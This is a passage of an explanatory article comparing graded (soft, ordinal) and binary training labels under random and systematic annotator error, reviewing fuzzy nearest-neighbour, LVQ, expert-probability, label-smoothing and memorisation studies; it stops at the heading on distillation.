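# Graded versus binary training labels under random and systematic annotator error

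## Graded labels, binary labels and the kinds of annotator error

In supervised machine learning, a program learns a task from examples paired with the right output for each. That output is the label, and the people who supply it are raters or annotators. A label can be binary, naming one class (this email is spam), or graded, giving a degree (this email is 80% likely to be spam). Raters make mistakes in both formats, and a model trained on their labels learns some of those mistakes.

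Pattern-recognition experiments from the 2000s reported that random label errors do less harm to classifiers (programs that sort items into classes) trained on graded labels. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but raters also make systematic errors that come from shared misconceptions, habits in using a scale, and consistent disagreements between groups. Whether graded labels also help against systematic errors is a separate question, which now matters in practice because developers train chatbots on graded judgements from people and other models.

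### Types of label and sources of grades

Raters might judge whether each answer in a question-and-answer dataset is correct. Suppose one item asks for the capital of Australia and the answer given is "Sydney", which is wrong because the capital is Canberra. A binary label, which researchers also call hard or crisp, marks this item either "correct" or "incorrect". A graded label is any label that expresses a degree, such as a 70% chance of being correct, six votes out of ten, or 4 on a scale of 5.

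A soft label is a graded label in the form of a probability distribution over the classes. De Vries and Thierens (2024) use the same definition in *Learning with Confidence*. If the classes are "correct" and "incorrect", a 70% chance of "correct" is written [0.7, 0.3], and a binary label is the extreme case [1, 0] or [0, 1]. One soft label can replace several binary ones, since expressing [0.75, 0.25] in binary form takes three "correct" labels and one "incorrect" label on the same item.

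An ordinal label comes from a list of ordered categories. Raters who compare two answers might choose among "negligibly better", "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better", the levels that Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give as an example. The label fixes the order of the levels and leaves the distances between them open. (Usage varies. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, write "ordinal label" for a label that names a single class.)

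A label of 0.7 can be produced in very different ways. The most direct is to ask one rater for a probability, which captures that rater's uncertainty if the rater can express it as a sensible number. With more than two classes, raters need help giving a full set of probabilities. Collins and colleagues asked raters of small images for the most probable class and optionally the runner-up, each with a probability, and for any classes that the image definitely did not show. If a rater answers 70% truck and 20% automobile, the researchers must decide how to assign the remaining 10%.

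The more common route is to collect binary labels from several raters and use the share of votes. For *M* raters the two calculations look alike:

- vote share for class *k* = (number of raters who chose *k*) / *M*
- average stated probability for class *k* = (sum of the raters' probabilities for *k*) / *M*

Vote shares and average stated probabilities can still differ widely. Collins and colleagues imagine raters who are all 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. Every rater votes for the likelier class, so it gets 100% of the votes even though its average stated probability is 51%. Vote shares measure disagreement between raters but miss doubt common to all of them. Collecting enough votes also takes a lot of labour. CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with vote-share labels, used about 51 raters per image.

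Another weakness of split votes is that raters disagree for many reasons. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) lists slips, badly drawn categories, ambiguous items, difficult items and differences of opinion. It cites figures for OntoNotes, a text collection in which annotators marked which expressions refer to the same thing. Annotator error accounted for 25% of the disagreements there, limits of the interface and labelling scheme for 43%, and ambiguity in the language for 31%. So a seven-to-three vote may reflect the item itself, or mostly the interface and labelling scheme.

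Rating scales are quick to use, but someone has to convert their levels to probabilities before a model can train on them. Afsharrad and colleagues cite one team that set its four levels of preference to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. They call this assignment arbitrary, which seems fair because the numbers aren't based on any measurement of the raters' behaviour.

Graded labels can also be computed instead of assigned by a rater. In distillation, researchers train a "student" model on the full output probabilities of a "teacher" model. These probabilities can add information about an item, because the teacher may have learnt from data that the student never sees, but they also include the teacher's mistakes. Another method averages the existing labels of similar items. If seven of the ten most similar answers in the dataset are labelled "correct", the item gets 0.7. This reduces the effect of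 an isolated labelling error, but it adds no new judgements, so it doesn't help if raters mislabelled all the similar answers too.

Label smoothing adds no information about the item. It shifts the same small share of every binary label to the other classes, so every "correct" becomes, for example, [0.95, 0.05], however hard the item was to judge. The original label can still be recovered from the smoothed one. If smoothing improves a model, the gain must come from its effect on training. Smoothing is therefore a useful control, because an experiment that compares graded labels only with plain binary ones cannot show whether the raters' doubts helped or whether any softening would have worked as well.

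### Three standard noise types

Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, attribute label errors to insufficient information, mistakes by the rater, subjective tasks, and faults in recording or transmitting the data. Their survey also provides the standard classification of label noise, which is based on what the probability of an error depends on.

In the simplest type of error, noise completely at random, every label has the same probability *p* of being wrong, regardless of the item or its true class. An example is a rater who accidentally presses the wrong key on one item in ten. With two classes and *p* = 1/2, the labels carry no information.

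In noise at random (the name is confusing, but it stuck) the error rate depends on the true class. Raters might let 20% of wrong answers pass as correct and reject only 5% of right ones, since a fluent wrong answer is easy to believe. A small table, the labelling matrix, describes this type completely:

| True class | Labelled "correct" | Labelled "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.05 |
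| Incorrect | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In noise not at random, or instance-dependent noise, the error rate also varies with the features of the item. For example, raters make more errors on a long proof than on a sum. The overall error rate is a poor guide to this kind of noise because, as Frénay and Verleysen note, it can be close to zero even when errors are concentrated in one region of the data.

Frénay and Kabán (2014) wrote in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* that researchers had not settled which type of error best describes real raters. Most experimenters add artificial errors to clean data, usually errors that don't depend on the item's features, so a good result often holds for a kind of error that the experimenter chose for convenience.

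Applying these types of error to soft labels requires a further decision, because a soft label can be slightly wrong. De Vries and Thierens multiply the soft label by the labelling matrix and then add random variation. At a uniform error rate of 20%, the multiplication turns a 0.9 for "correct" into 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The same rate flips one in five binary labels and leaves the rest unchanged. "20% noise" therefore affects the two formats differently, and a comparison between them depends partly on how the experimenter translated the noise from one format to the other.

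### Errors that repeat

Frénay and Verleysen restrict their survey to cases where labelling errors are independent of one another and raters supply no measure of confidence. Both restrictions matter a great deal for graded labels.

Random error averages out over many labels. Systematic error follows a pattern tied to the item, the rater or the scale, and at least part of it remains however many labels one collects. For example, if each of eleven raters independently has a 30% chance of misjudging an item, a majority vote is wrong about 8% of the time, and adding raters pushes that figure towards zero. But if 70% of people believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the majority of eleven raters would be wrong about 92% of the time, even if they never conferred, and adding raters would increase that figure.

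Random and systematic errors affect models differently. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. After random corruption, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it had mostly ignored the errors. They then simulated a rater who overused the rarest of five labels, and the network learned the overuse. Where agreement between raters was low, its test scores overstated its real performance because the test labels had the same fault. If the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with agreement above 0.8, a value that computational linguists widely took as a guarantee of good data. The simulation covers one habit in one artificial dataset, but the mechanism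 is general, because learning algorithms fit regularities in their training data and repeated errors are among them.

Systematic error comes in at least three kinds, and grades could plausibly act differently on each.

Shared bias is error that all or most raters make in the same direction on the same items, as with Sydney. If every rater makes the same error, it can't be detected from their votes. Uma and colleagues show a photograph officially labelled "street" that every annotator labelled "inside city". The 100% vote share gave no sign of a possible error. It is debatable whether the annotators were wrong, because the categories overlap and Uma and colleagues consider the annotators' choice acceptable. Stated probabilities might reveal shared bias if the raters privately have doubts, but if they are confidently wrong, a grade records both the mistake and their confidence in it.

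Asking for grades introduces only one new kind of error, which comes from how an individual rater uses the scale. Many raters may share the same habit. One person types 100% whenever an answer looks fine, while another never goes above 80% or avoids the ends of a five-point scale. Miscalibration is a regular gap between the probabilities a rater states and how often that rater is right. A badly miscalibrated rater can still put every item on the right side of 50%, in which case binary labels from the same person would contain no errors.

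The remaining kind of error is lasting disagreement between groups of raters. For example, raters who date the start of the Second World War to Japan's invasion of China in 1937 will consistently mark the answer "1939" wrong. Such disagreement has much the same effect as error on a model that must learn a single standard, though it may be odd to call it error, since each group is applying its own standard correctly. Averaging the groups' labels produces a number that may describe neither group.

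Asking a rater the same question twice can help show whether their disagreement with others is lasting or just wavering. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes a grid that combines agreement between raters with each rater's consistency over time. Disagreement between raters suggests differing perspectives if they stick to their own answers, and an ambiguous or difficult item if they don't. The grid misses errors that raters share and repeat. For example, if raters all firmly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will agree with each other and with their own earlier answers, so the grid will class the item as straightforward and their labels as good quality.

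### What counts as robust

Robustness is how well a trained model does on correct labels as the errors in its training labels increase. It has two parts, the level that the model reaches at a given error rate and the drop from its level with error-free training labels. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, show how easily the two come apart. The usual measure of the drop is the relative loss of accuracy, (A₀ − Aₓ) / A₀, where A₀ is accuracy after clean training and Aₓ is accuracy after training with *x*% errors. Some invented numbers:

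| Method | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 20% errors | Drop in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 10 | 10.5% |
| B | 80% | 78% | 2 | 2.5% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Method A loses five times as many points as method B and still ends seven points ahead. The coin flip loses nothing, so it is the most robust of the three by relative loss alone. Sáez and colleagues propose a combined score, (100 − Aₓ) / A₀, in which lower is better. It ranks the three sensibly (0.16 for A, 0.28 for B and 1.00 for the coin flip), but a single number doesn't show how much of the result comes from starting accuracy and how much from relative loss. If two methods both end at 85%, the one that started higher, and so fell further, gets the better score. A claim that graded labels "suffer less" from errors could be about either part, so it is worth checking which one an experiment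 measured.

It also matters whether the model is meant to predict the right class, which accuracy measures, or the right probability. Suppose that 60% of raters call an answer correct, and that one model gives it a probability of 0.60 and another 0.95. Both models pick "correct", so they get the same accuracy score. Cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the mismatch between two distributions, is 0.67 for the first model and 1.23 for the second, which is overconfident. Uma and colleagues compared training methods under both kinds of evaluation and found that the ranking of the methods depended critically on which kind was used. Scoring against votes can also reward a model for reproducing the raters' errors. If 70% of raters accept the false answer Sydney, a model scores best by giving it a probability of 0.7.

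Chatbot training involves both goals. A reward model learns from preference judgements to score responses, and developers then use its scores to train the chatbot. Raters typically see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns scores whose difference predicts that choice, usually through a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. The size of the difference can matter as well as its sign, because the chatbot trains on the scores themselves.

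An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a human rater. It can return a verdict, a mark out of ten, or the probability it assigns to the word "correct", so it can produce every label type above. However, ten calls to the same judge use the same trained network, so taking a vote among them is more like asking one rater ten times than asking ten raters.

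## The pattern-recognition experiments behind the claim

The claim that random errors affect graded labels less came from work on one of the simplest classifiers, the nearest-neighbour rule. To classify a new item, the rule finds the few labelled items most similar to it and takes a majority vote among their labels. Because the rule does nothing else, one can trace how a single wrong label affects the result.

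### Voting with graded labels

Keller, Gray and Givens (1985), in *A Fuzzy K-Nearest Neighbor Algorithm*, objected to giving every neighbour an equal vote. Where two classes overlap, an untypical example counts as much as a typical one, and the result doesn't show how close the vote was. They turned to fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1, and gave each stored item a degree of membership in every class, with the degrees adding up to 1. They interpreted each degree as a measure of how typical the item is of the class, not as a probability, but the labels have the same form as soft labels.

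The version that later experimenters borrowed works like this:

1. For each stored item, find its own *k* nearest neighbours and count their labels. The item's membership in the class on its label is 0.51 + 0.49 × (share of those neighbours with the same label). Its membership in any other class is 0.49 × (share of those neighbours with that other label).
2. For a new item, find the *K* nearest stored items. (*K* is a separate setting from *k*.)
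3. Weight each of them by 1/*d*^(2/(*m*−1)), where *d* is its distance from the new item and *m* controls how fast the weight falls. At *m* = 2, the value that Keller and colleagues used, a neighbour twice as far away counts a quarter as much.
4. For each class, take the weighted average of the neighbours' memberships. The class with the highest average wins, and the average itself indicates how clear the win was.

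The 0.51 in the first step keeps an item's original label ranked highest, so its neighbours can reduce confidence in that label but can't replace it.

Suppose that a new answer is in fact correct, and that its three nearest neighbours are equally far from it, so that the weights drop out. Neighbour A is correct and has the right label. Neighbour B is also correct, but a rater marked it "incorrect" by accident. Neighbour C really is incorrect. With *k* = 7, the degrees of "correct" come out as follows (the counts are invented):

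| Neighbour | Binary label | Its own neighbours labelled "correct" | Keller's formula | Plain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 of 7 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B (mislabelled) | 0 | 6 of 7 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| C | 0 | 3 of 7 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.33 | | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The binary vote is two to one for "incorrect", which is the wrong answer. Keller's formula narrowly gives the right answer. The plain share of neighbours gives it by a comfortable margin, because it doesn't add 0.51 in favour of B's wrong label.

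Keller and colleagues didn't add any label errors, so their results provide little evidence about robustness. They left out one item at a time, classified it from the rest, and averaged the number of mistakes over votes of one to nine neighbours. The fuzzy rule made about one fewer mistake than the ordinary rule on each dataset, with 4.7 against 5.9 on 150 iris flowers of three subspecies and 20.2 against 21.4 on 242 artificial items from two overlapping classes. Most of the gain on the artificial items disappeared when five or more neighbours were used to compute each graded label. Keller and colleagues put more weight on the memberships as a warning of possible mistakes, because in most settings well under half of the misclassified items had a membership above 0.8 in the wrong class.

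### Adding errors on purpose

Two decades later, El Gayar, Schwenker and Palm (2006), in *A Study of the Robustness of KNN Classifiers Trained Using Soft Labels*, compared the two rules on corrupted labels. They cite a detailed comparison by Kuncheva that found neither rule clearly more accurate on ordinary data.

The experiments used five data sets with overlapping classes: the iris flowers, two artificial sets, photographs of 20 objects, and satellite data on six types of ground. The researchers flipped between 5% and 95% of the binary training labels at random, then computed graded labels from the corrupted ones. Two of the methods for this were Keller's formula and the plain share of neighbours in each class, both with *k* = 7 in the main results.

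Their third method, which was new, used clusters. An algorithm first groups the items by their features, ignoring the labels, and assigns every item a degree of membership in each cluster. The method then gives each cluster a soft label by adding up, for each class, the memberships of the items with that binary label. To find an item's degree for a class, it multiplies the item's membership in each cluster by that cluster's degree for the class and keeps the largest product. One wrong label among many in a cluster barely changes the cluster's soft label, so it barely changes the items' labels.

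El Gayar and colleagues report that the fuzzy rule seemed to remain robust at error rates of up to 45% on one artificial set, 65% on the iris flowers, 75% on the other artificial set, and 95% on the photographs and the satellite data. The cluster-based labels gave the most stable accuracy on most sets.

If every flipped label moves to a different class, chosen evenly, then at 95% errors an item in the six-class satellite data has a 5% chance of keeping its right label and a 19% chance of getting each of the five wrong ones. A classifier that treats such labels as correct should do worse than guessing. So either the flipping procedure left many labels unchanged, or "robust" at that level means only that the fuzzy rule was more accurate than the ordinary one, though still too inaccurate to be useful. The lower figures of 45% for two classes and 65% for three are more believable, because under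 the same assumption the labels become pure chance at 50% and 67% errors, so these figures would be close to the highest error rates any method could tolerate.

Thiel, Sonntag and Schwenker (2008), at the same institute in Ulm, tried a different classifier, learning vector quantisation (LVQ), in *Experiments with Supervised Fuzzy LVQ*. LVQ summarises the training data in a small set of prototypes, here 35, and classifies a new item by the nearest one. During training it takes the items one at a time and moves the nearest prototype towards the item if their labels match and away if they don't. A mislabelled item therefore moves a good prototype away as far as a correct label would have moved it closer.

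In the fuzzy version, the size of the move is proportional to *S* − 0.5, where *S* measures how similar the two soft labels are. The simplest measure multiplies the labels class by class and adds the results. Keller's formula gives the mislabelled neighbour B in the table the label [0.42, 0.58] and neighbour A the label [0.93, 0.07]. B pushes a prototype labelled [0.9, 0.1] away with a strength of 0.06, while A pulls it closer with a strength of 0.34.

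Thiel and colleagues tested both versions on 840 pictures of fruit in seven classes. They switched a randomly chosen fraction of the training labels to other classes, then derived soft labels from the result. With no added errors, ordinary LVQ did best. Its accuracy dropped sharply somewhere between 10% and 30% errors, depending on the image features used, and a fuzzy version overtook it. Labels from Keller's formula did best just after that point, and cluster-based labels did best at higher error rates. Soft labels alone didn't ensure good accuracy, though, since Keller's labels performed poorly with a different similarity measure.

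In this experiment, performance with graded labels started lower but fell less. It started lower partly because Thiel and colleagues had tuned the clustering so that, even before they added errors, the top class of the soft label matched the original label for only about 70% of the items. Someone with fairly clean labels would have done better to keep them binary.

They expected the advantage under noise to carry over to other classifiers, and said they would test support vector machines and radial basis function networks, two standard classifiers that can learn from soft labels. Thiel (2008), in *Classification on Soft Labels Is Robust against Label Noise*, then compared individual classifiers and ensembles, which combine the answers of several classifiers, again under artificial noise. The paper's title states its conclusion, which is the most general form of the claim.

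### Experts who state probabilities

A formula produced the grades in all of these experiments. In a separate line of work, mostly at the University of Pittsburgh, experts supplied the grades themselves; for example, a doctor might put the probability of a disease at 80%. The aim was to save labour, since a probability separates clear cases from marginal ones and a model might therefore learn as much from fewer labelled patients.

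In papers from 2011 to 2013, Nguyen, Valizadegan and Hauskrecht trained models on the order of annotators' probabilities instead of their exact values. People often can't state probabilities consistently, and a model trained to reproduce them also fits the inconsistencies. With the order-based method, if a doctor gives one patient 80% and another 60%, the model has to give the first patient a higher score, by any margin. Random errors of a few points then matter only when they change the order.

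Xue and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Learning of Classification Models from Noisy Soft-Labels*, point out that the number of pairs in this method grows with the square of the number of items, so 300 patients produce 44,850 pairs. The method also treats all pairs alike, although noise is much more likely to reverse the order of two items rated 61% and 60% than of two rated 95% and 5%. They therefore sorted the items by stated probability into bins of equal size and required the model only to place each item on the right side of every boundary between bins. Their rule of thumb sets the number of bins at the cube root of the number of items, rounded down. For 300 patients, this gives six bins, five boundaries and 1,500 requirements instead of 44,850. The pairs that noise is most likely to reverse usually fall in the same bin, where the method doesn't constrain their order.

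Xue and Hauskrecht simulated expert labels by rescaling the numerical scores in a public housing data set to serve as probabilities. They defined the top 30% of houses as the positive class. Without added noise, every method that used the graded labels beat a support vector machine trained on binary ones. One of these methods was Gaussian process regression, which Peng and colleagues had proposed for probabilistic labels in 2014. It predicts an item's value by assuming that similar items have similar values.

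Xue and Hauskrecht then added normally distributed noise to the graded labels, at average levels of 10% and 30%. The model fitted directly to the probabilities deteriorated markedly at both levels. The methods based on order or bins were much more robust, and the binned version was the most consistent. This qualifies the claim from Ulm, because the robustness of graded labels depended on how closely the model tried to reproduce the grades.

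### Whether the grade or the averaging did the work

The Ulm experiments confound the use of graded labels with the number of labels counted. With equal weights, averaging the plain shares of the three neighbours in the table above gives the same result as pooling all their neighbours' labels (6 + 6 + 3 = 15 of 21, or 0.71). So the fuzzy rule with *K* = 3 and *k* = 7 is an ordinary binary vote using up to 21 labels (fewer if the neighbourhoods overlap), and the experiments compare it with a binary vote using three. If there are two classes, all the nearby items truly belong to the same one, and 30% of their labels are wrong at random, a vote of three fails about 22% of the time and a vote of 21 different items about 3%. The fuzzy rule would therefore show a large improvement even though no annotator had expressed doubt about any item.

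El Gayar and colleagues varied the number of voters from three to nine and found roughly the same ranking of methods. This only partly answers the objection, because the number of hidden voters behind the fuzzy rule also grows, from 21 to as many as 63.

Soft labels alone also cannot explain the gain in a nearest-neighbour vote, because label smoothing never changes which class wins when the neighbours have equal weights. With a 5% shift, two votes against one become 1.95 against 1.05. The fuzzy rule's improvement therefore had to come from the other items' labels. Theory also suggests that averaging over neighbours can be enough, even with binary labels. *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* proves that the ordinary rule converges at the same rate under symmetric noise (errors equally likely in every direction) as it does with clean labels. Under asymmetric noise,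 it still classifies all but a handful of items correctly.

A fairer test would have given the binary classifier the same averaging, for instance by replacing each label with the majority label among the item's neighbours. Neither El Gayar and colleagues nor Thiel and colleagues reports such a test. Their results therefore support only the narrower claim that pooling labels from similar items protects a classifier from random errors.

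The grades did matter in the LVQ experiment, however. Keller's formula never changes an item's top class, so rounding its output to a binary label would bring back every error. The labels helped only through their degrees, which determined how large an adjustment the algorithm made. Graded labels were a good way to record the evidence from neighbouring items, but that evidence was already in the binary data.

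It is also debatable whether the two label types received comparable amounts of error. In both Ulm studies with full noise procedures, the same flipped labels fed both formats, and Thiel and colleagues chose this design so that the noise levels would correspond. The two formats therefore started with the same errors, but averaging removed many of them from the graded labels before training began. Under the same assumptions as before, with 30% of the binary labels wrong, the plain share among seven neighbours would favour the wrong class for only about 13% of items, while the binary classifier would still train on the labels that were 30% wrong.

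Xue and Hauskrecht describe adding noise to the graded labels but don't specify whether they recalculated the binary labels afterwards. If they didn't, the binary model trained on clean labels throughout, which would put graded labels at an unusual disadvantage. If they did, only houses near the 30% cut-off could easily have changed class. Their binned method also uses both binary and graded labels, so it isn't a direct comparison of the two formats. The housing scores contained fine, accurate detail that a doctor's estimates might lack, so the advantage of clean graded labels is unsurprising.

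None of these experiments included systematic errors, which repeat. El Gayar and colleagues and Thiel and colleagues flipped labels at random, and Xue and Hauskrecht drew their noise from a normal distribution. Random error is the most favourable kind for the Ulm methods, because a random error usually has correct labels around it, while a repeated one may not. De Vries and Thierens, among others, later tested miscalibrated grades.

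Grades from real raters lack the same protection, because a rater who answers "70%" hasn't averaged the labels of seven similar items. The rater's doubt can make up for that only if raters tend to be less sure when they are wrong.

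## Why graded labels help against random error

Thiel's general claim about soft labels needs an argument that doesn't rely on pooling if it is to cover grades from individual raters. The usual statistical argument is that a grade carries more information than a yes or no, so a model needs fewer grades to average out random errors. This is sound, but binary labels withstand random errors better than it implies, and with enough labels, grades lose most of their advantage for picking the right class.

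### How many votes one grade is worth

Suppose 70% of qualified raters would call an answer correct, and a model should learn this figure of 0.7. A binary label records the vote of one rater picked at random. It is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its variance (the average squared distance from 0.7) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If a rater instead estimates the figure directly as a grade, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1, the variance of the grade is 0.1² = 0.01. The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of 0.21/*n*, so it takes 21 votes to match the precision of one such grade.

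The number of votes a grade is worth depends on the rater and the item. If the rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, a grade is worth about five votes, but at 0.46 it is worth only one. Votes hardly vary on an answer that 95% of raters would accept, so even a grade with the smaller error is worth fewer than five votes there, and grades save the most labour on items where raters are divided.

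The calculation also assumes that votes split 70 to 30. They won't if every rater estimates a figure near 0.7 and then rounds it, as in Collins and colleagues' example of raters who are all 51% sure. If the raters' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 98% of the votes would go to "correct".

Statisticians call rounding graded scores to two values dichotomisation. Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang (2008), in *Consequences of dichotomization*, call it harmful for both estimation and hypothesis testing. The classical result gives the loss from splitting a normally distributed quantity at its median. Suppose raters score *n* chatbot answers, the scores have a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher wants the average score.

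1. The average of the *n* scores has a variance of σ²/*n*.
2. If the researcher records only whether each score is above the median, the share above it has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/*n* = 1/(4*n*).
3. When the true average rises by a small amount *d*, the share above the old cut rises by about *d*/(σ√(2π)).
4. Working back from the share to the average therefore multiplies the variance by 2πσ², which gives πσ²/(2*n*).

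The ratio of the first variance to the last is 2/π, so the split keeps about 64% of the information, and 157 split scores carry as much information as 100 full ones. A split away from the middle loses more information. By the same method, a split one standard deviation from the average keeps 44%, and a split two standard deviations away keeps 13%.

The saving is much smaller in the median split (1.6 to 1) than in the voting example (21 to 1). In the median split, the scores vary equally in both formats, and the binary version loses only detail. In the voting example, the grade also removes the random variation that comes from which rater votes. Real raters probably fall between the two, depending on how well they can judge the underlying probability, of which a single vote is only one sample.

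### Binary labels under random flips

None of this shows that random errors lead a model trained on binary labels to the wrong class. Suppose that slips flip each binary label with probability ρ, whatever the item. An item with a true probability *p* of being labelled "correct" can now get that label in two ways: it was going to get it and no flip occurred, or it was going to be labelled "incorrect" and a flip did occur. The new probability is

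*p*′ = (1 − ρ)*p* + ρ(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2ρ)*p* + ρ

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

*p*′ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(*p* − ½)

As long as ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, and *p*′ stays on the same side of one half as *p*. The flips pull every probability towards the middle but never across it:

| True probability | After 10% flips | After 30% flips | After 45% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
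| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

A model that accurately learns these new probabilities picks the same classes as one trained on clean labels. *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any number of classes. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the class that was originally most probable remains so until 90% of the labels are wrong.

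Flipped labels increase the amount of data needed to pick the right class. Telling 0.58 from 0.5 takes about seven times as many labels as telling 0.7 from 0.5, and telling 0.52 from 0.5 takes about 120 times as many. Grades help with this task mainly by reducing the number of labels needed. They help more with predicting the right probability, because a model trained on flipped labels settles on 0.58 instead of 0.7 even with unlimited data. A developer who knows the flip rate, here 0.3, can reverse the formula, since (0.58 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.7, but the rate is often unknown.

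Unequal flip rates are worse. If slips turn 30% of the positive labels negative and 10% of the negative labels positive, then

*p*′ = 0.7*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.6*p* + 0.1

The learned probability reaches one half only when *p* = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The model therefore rejects every item with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.67, and more data only makes it do so more consistently. With the labelling matrix from the first section, in which raters accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, the threshold moves the other way, to 0.4. The flips are still independent, but they are more likely in one direction than the other, so their effect doesn't average out. The harm depends on how many items fall between the old threshold and the new one, which may be very few if most answers are clearly right or wrong. The harm is easy to repair when the error rates are known. In the 30%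 and 10% case, accepting every item with a learned probability above 0.4 restores the original decisions.

### Memorised errors

The derivation for equal flips assumes that a model learns the average label of many similar items, but a large neural network has enough parameters to fit each training label separately, including the wrong ones.

Lienen and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation*, show this happening in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted 25% of the training labels and followed a standard image network through training. At first the network assigned most of the mislabelled photographs to their true classes, because the correct labels dominated the training. Once it had fitted the correct labels well, it learned the wrong ones too. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer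 network goes through the same two stages on simplified data, which helps to explain why stopping training early or leaving out suspicious items works.

Memorising corrupted labels makes a network much less accurate. In Lienen and Hüllermeier's tests, accuracy on new photographs was 79% with a quarter of the training labels corrupted, 55% with half and 30% with three quarters. With ten classes, a learner with unlimited data would still pick the right class at any corruption rate below 90%, so the lost accuracy comes from finite data and from how the network uses it.

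Grades make memorisation less harmful. A network that memorises a grade of 0.6 for an item whose true probability is 0.7 has learned a small error, while one that memorises a flipped binary label has learned the wrong class. In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) prove that, in the ideal case where the labels are the exact probabilities and the network is flexible enough to represent them, the best possible model also fits every training label perfectly. Fitting the labels then does not conflict with learning the true probabilities, whereas fitting binary labels on doubtful items does.

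### Label smoothing as a test case

Label smoothing shows how much softening labels can help by itself against random errors. In theory it should not help, because, as Lukasik and colleagues point out, smoothing amounts to adding more symmetric noise and, like such noise, leaves the most likely class unchanged if data are plentiful.

Label smoothing often helped in practice. Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels in three image collections with random ones, and smoothing improved accuracy on clean test images in all three. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy rose only slightly, from 70.9% to 71.6%. Forward correction, a method that builds an assumed flip rate into the training, reached 73.4%. Smoothing also reduced memorisation of wrong labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Without smoothing, the network assigned 40% of the mislabelled training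 images to their true class and 18% to the wrong class on the label. With a fifth of each label spread over all the classes, those figures were 53% and 8%.

Their explanation is that smoothing discourages large weights, which keeps a network from changing its decisions to fit a few odd labels. In a linear model trained on centred data with squared error, smoothing at level α multiplies every weight by 1 − α. They also simulated two well-separated classes and flipped 5% of the labels in one of them. The flips moved the boundary towards that class, and smoothing gradually moved it back. An ordinary penalty on large weights had a similar effect, so this benefit is not specific to soft labels.

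Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argue that smoothing becomes harmful when there are many errors. Their reasoning is that random flips already smooth the labels. If 30% of the labels on similar items are wrong, the average label for a positive item is [0.7, 0.3], the same as smoothing a clean label at a rate of 0.6. More smoothing overshoots. If *r*\* is the best smoothing rate for clean two-class data and *e* is the flip rate, the best rate for the noisy data is

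*r* = (*r*\* − 2*e*)/(1 − 2*e*)

For *r*\* = 0.2, the smoothing rate is positive when fewer than 10% of labels are flipped, zero at 10% and −1 at 30%. A negative rate makes labels more extreme than binary ones. At −1, the label [1, 0] becomes [1.5, −0.5], which is no longer a probability distribution but still works in the training formula. On average, this exaggeration cancels the softening caused by the flips.

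The formula shows how to recover the confidence of a model trained on clean labels. It doesn't explain a loss of accuracy, because with unlimited data even excessive smoothing leaves the favourite class in place. Any such loss must arise in finite training, where the evidence is mixed. The table gives accuracy on test images after symmetric flips, with the best result from the positive smoothing rates that each group tried, a choice that flatters smoothing:

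| Source | Images | Wrong labels | Binary | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukasik and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 40% | 50.7% | 56.5% |
| Lukasik and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 60% | 37.6% | 44.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 60% | 38.1% | 41.6% |
| Lienen and Hüllermeier | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
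| Lienen and Hüllermeier | CIFAR-100 | 50% | 37.2% | 39.8% |

Smoothing helped on CIFAR-100 even with 60% errors, including in Wei and colleagues' experiments, where negative smoothing rates did better still (46.5%). On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that smoothing helped at 20% errors and hurt slightly at 60%, while Lienen and Hüllermeier found it slightly harmful at every level they tested. When Lienen and Hüllermeier trained on labels with real human mistakes, smoothing made little difference (83% with or without it on one set of CIFAR-10 labels, and 54% against 53% on CIFAR-100). The two groups' binary results also differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues' network reached 80% with 40% errors, while Lienen and Hüllermeier's reached 55% with 50%, so details of the training procedure may matter more than smoothing.

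Softness alone can therefore protect a network from random errors, but not reliably. Some of the benefit of human grades may be available without asking raters for grades.

### Distillation as variance reduction

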